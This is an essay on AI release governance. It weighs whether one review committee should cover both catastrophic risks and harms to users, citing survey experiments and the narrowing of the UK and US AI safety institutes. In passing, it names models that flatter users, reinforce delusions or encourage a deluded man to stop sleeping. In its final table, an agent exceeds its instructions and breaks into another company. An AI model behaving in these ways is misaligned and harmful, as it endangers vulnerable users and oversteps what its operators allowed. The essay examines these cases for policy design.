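People who favor a separate review mostly accept that user harm matters, but they worry that common dangers will take the same reviewers' time away from rare ones. A committee that hears about suicides every week may keep postponing its discussion of a pandemic that hasn't happened, and a mistake about the pandemic couldn't be corrected afterward. OpenAI gives a version of this argument for the high bar in its Preparedness Framework.

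A committee could protect that time without splitting in two, for example by finishing the biology review of a model before discussing anything else about it. But its members could drop that rule in a busy month, whereas a separate body would have no other work to distract it.

The two ends of the range also need different experts. A virologist can tell whether a model's advice would rescue a failed experiment, and a psychiatrist can tell whether a reply would calm someone who is paranoid, but neither can easily check the other's work. Virologists and hackers can't easily check each other's work either, yet OpenAI covers biology and cybersecurity in one framework. However, tests in both of those fields measure the most a model can do, not how it usually behaves. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price asks why people shouldn't care about both short-term and long-term risks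 from AI, and the connections between them. He favors a "joined-up approach" because specialists working apart may use their effort inefficiently.

Harms to users are also easier to correct after release, though the slow retirement of GPT-4o suggests that the pre-release review should still cover some of them.

The most practical objection to a wide remit is that "harm to users" has no obvious limit. Sam Altman expressed this worry when he said that OpenAI isn't the "moral police". Harm could include erotica, harsh political jokes or a companion chatbot that an adult knowingly prefers to dating. A committee that could stop a release over any of these would end up ruling on taste and speech, and people who disagreed with its rulings might stop trusting it on bioweapons too. The committee could also delay a model that helps far more people than it upsets.

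A developer can avoid much of this by defining user harm narrowly, which could mean including suicide, self-harm, psychosis and dependence that damages a person's life, but excluding offence and bad taste. Dependence would still be hard to judge, because an adult may value a relationship that a clinician considers unhealthy. But preventing a model from encouraging a deluded man to stop sleeping raises no serious question of free expression or adult choice.

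### Does attention to one end crowd out the other?

Critics of talk about existential risk say it diverts attention from present harms, while supporters of a separate review for catastrophic risks fear that present harms will distract from those risks.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the critics' claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people in total. Participants in the first and third were American, and half of those in the second were British. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. In the first experiment, participants then rated what AI could do. In the second, they rated how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter. In the third,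 they rated all three.

The catastrophic headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

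This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about present harms, but it doesn't show what months of coverage would do. The immediate harms in the article are mainly bias, misinformation and job losses, so the result may not carry over to chatbots and suicide. The article also focuses on whether catastrophic headlines distract from immediate harms, whereas the case for a separate review depends on immediate harms distracting from catastrophic ones.

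We can infer even less from public opinion about a committee's time. A person can become more worried about pandemics without becoming less worried about suicide, but an hour the committee spends on one can't be spent on the other. Suppose five part-time members each have 20 hours to review a model. If each spends 12 hours on the biology evidence, each has eight left for everything else, however much they care about mental health. More staff would ease the problem. Nathan Calvin, of the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic" about Kolter's committee, particularly if it could hire staff.

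Surveys also can't show who gets funding or sets the agenda. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, makes this point about Hoes and Gilardi's result. It contrasts that result with Domínguez Hernández and colleagues' argument that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) concludes that talk of catastrophe could distract from current harms if it were abstract, concerned only systems that don't yet exist and explicitly played down those harms. The paper adds that companies have their own reason to care about immediate harms because these can damage their brands. That reason is weaker when users like the behavior that harms them, as many did with GPT-4o.

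Lawmakers have addressed both ends of the range of severity. American state legislatures introduced around 100 bills on chatbots in 2026, and 16 became law, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026). Illinois enacted its law on catastrophic AI risk in the same year. But legislatures have many members and can give each subject to a different committee, so their record is little evidence of whether five people who review every major release could cover both.

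OpenAI's record at most suggests that one danger crowded out another. In August 2026, the company slowed Astra over hacking and released a ChatGPT update that had done worse on self-harm. But it had a separate reason for releasing the update, and different teams may have handled the two decisions. The committee's agendas and hours would be much better evidence, but OpenAI doesn't publish them.

### What institutions kept when they narrowed their scope

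Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to study dangers such as AI-assisted weapons and loss of control. Meyer (2025) reports in Fortune that it also focused partly on social risks such as misinformation and bias. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute wouldn't focus on bias or freedom of speech. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, insisted that its focus had been on security from the start.

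Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, explained the change in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. The institute would concentrate on "serious AI risks with security implications", including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse (Kyle, 2025). These range from mass killing to crimes against one person, so the new limit wasn't based simply on the number of victims. Kyle also named other government programmes that would deal with bias, which makes the institute's narrower remit easier to defend.

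The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI's effects on society, as saying he was "deeply concerned" about the agency's narrower focus. AI Now, an American research institute, saw the agency's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence and national security. A narrower remit can change which parts of government an institute works with, as well as which harms it studies.

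But the AI Security Institute continued to study emotional dependence. Its researchers worked with the University of Oxford on the trial of warm and cold chatbots. In a representative British survey, the institute found that 33% of people had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily.

The institute also studied an online forum for users of Character.AI's companions. During one service outage, posts per hour rose to more than 30 times the average. Many people described anxiety, low mood or restlessness, and some said they had been sleeping badly or neglecting responsibilities. The posts show what losing a companion is like for some users, but any popular service gets a burst of complaints when it fails, and the people who post are probably among its most attached users.

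The institute also funded a Trinity College Dublin laboratory to investigate the risks of AI companions, including emotional dependence, according to Engineers Ireland.

The AI Security Institute's list of posts gives a rough idea of how it divides its attention. It labelled one post "Human Influence" before the renaming and four afterwards, so the narrower remit didn't end this work. Two of those four are from 2026, one about sycophancy and the other about whether chatbots say they are AI when asked. At least ten of the roughly 40 posts from 2026 concern cyberattacks or models' hacking ability. Some posts have no label, and one long study can take more work than several short posts, but security clearly takes up most of the list.

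The United States made a similar change in June 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. In July 2026, the British and American bodies published a joint assessment of the hacking ability of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Governments have an advantage in this work because their national security agencies hold secrets about weapons and attackers that companies can't see. But companies hold the most useful data on how chatbots treat lonely users, so governments don't have the same advantage in studying that.

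The *International AI Safety Report* also narrowed its scope in 2026. It dropped bias, environmental damage, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks", meaning those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. It still discusses both biological weapons and emotional dependence on chatbots. Covering that range is easier for the report than it would be for a release committee, because more than 100 experts contributed and the report doesn't make policy recommendations, let alone decide whether to stop a model's release.

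Both the report and the British institute chose harms mainly by their connection to advancing AI. The institute says it studies social effects that are "closely coupled with capability progress". That test includes dependence on increasingly humanlike chatbots, but it could leave out a harmful behavior that a weak model shares with a strong one. For a release decision, it would make more sense to ask whether releasing the model could make the harm worse, whatever its cause.

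### Three ways to organise the review

One committee could apply a single standard to every harm, such as expected deaths or whether each risk is as low as reasonably practicable. This is the best design for weighing one harm against another, as in the case of GPT-5. But the committee would have to decide how much extra weight to give a disaster, and a small change in that weight can reverse the ranking of harms. If it used a vaguer standard, such as whether the model is "safe enough", its members would still make that decision, but without disclosing it.

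Alternatively, one committee could apply separate standards. For weapons, it could keep OpenAI's capability thresholds and required safeguards. For user harm, it could block the release of any model that did clearly worse than its predecessor on the same mental-health tests. The committee wouldn't need to measure suicides and pandemics on a common scale, and outsiders could see which standard a model had failed.

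This design handles conflicts between the two standards badly, because a model might meet one only by failing the other. It also depends on the same few people understanding both kinds of evidence and enforcing both standards, so both reviews would suffer if the company pressed them to hurry. The user standard could become a formality if the committee had no clinicians and routinely accepted the company's explanation for a bad score.

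A third option is two committees, each with a veto. Experts on user harm would then have real power, which OpenAI's well-being council lacked when it objected to adult mode. Neither group could trade away the other's concerns, and an urgent cyber problem wouldn't take time from the mental-health review.

Two vetoes also mean more mistaken delays. If each committee wrongly blocked 10% of good releases, and their mistakes were independent, together they would block 19%. Each would be blamed for harm it let through but much less for benefits it delayed, so both would have a reason to be too cautious. A model could also go back and forth between the committees for repairs. If the user-harm committee made the company retrain a model to be less flattering, the weapons committee would have to check that the retraining hadn't weakened the model's refusals.

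The designs would probably deal with four difficult cases as follows.

| Case | One committee, one standard | One committee, separate standards | Two committees, each with a veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model passes every weapons test but reinforces delusions more than the last one | Depends on the weight given to disasters | Fails the user standard | The user-harm committee blocks it |
| A much less flattering model may help novices make weapons, and its safeguards aren't ready | Can weigh the delay's cost to users | Fails the weapons standard, though the committee can see the cost to users | The weapons committee blocks it and may never consider that cost |
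| A model helps a teenager rehearse a shooting | Counts, but a few deaths may look small beside a pandemic | Missed unless one of the standards names it | Each committee may leave it to the other |
| An agent exceeds its instructions and breaks into another company | Hard to express in expected deaths | Needs a third standard | Falls outside both remits unless one committee takes it on |

One committee with separate standards seems to have the faults that are easiest to fix. The company could add clinicians, reserve time for catastrophic risks and write standards for shootings and runaway agents. It would be harder to get two committees to consider the downsides of their own delays, or to get the public to agree on how many separate deaths are as bad as one disaster. But if the single committee kept waiving its standard for harm to users, giving a second committee a veto might be worth the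 extra delay.
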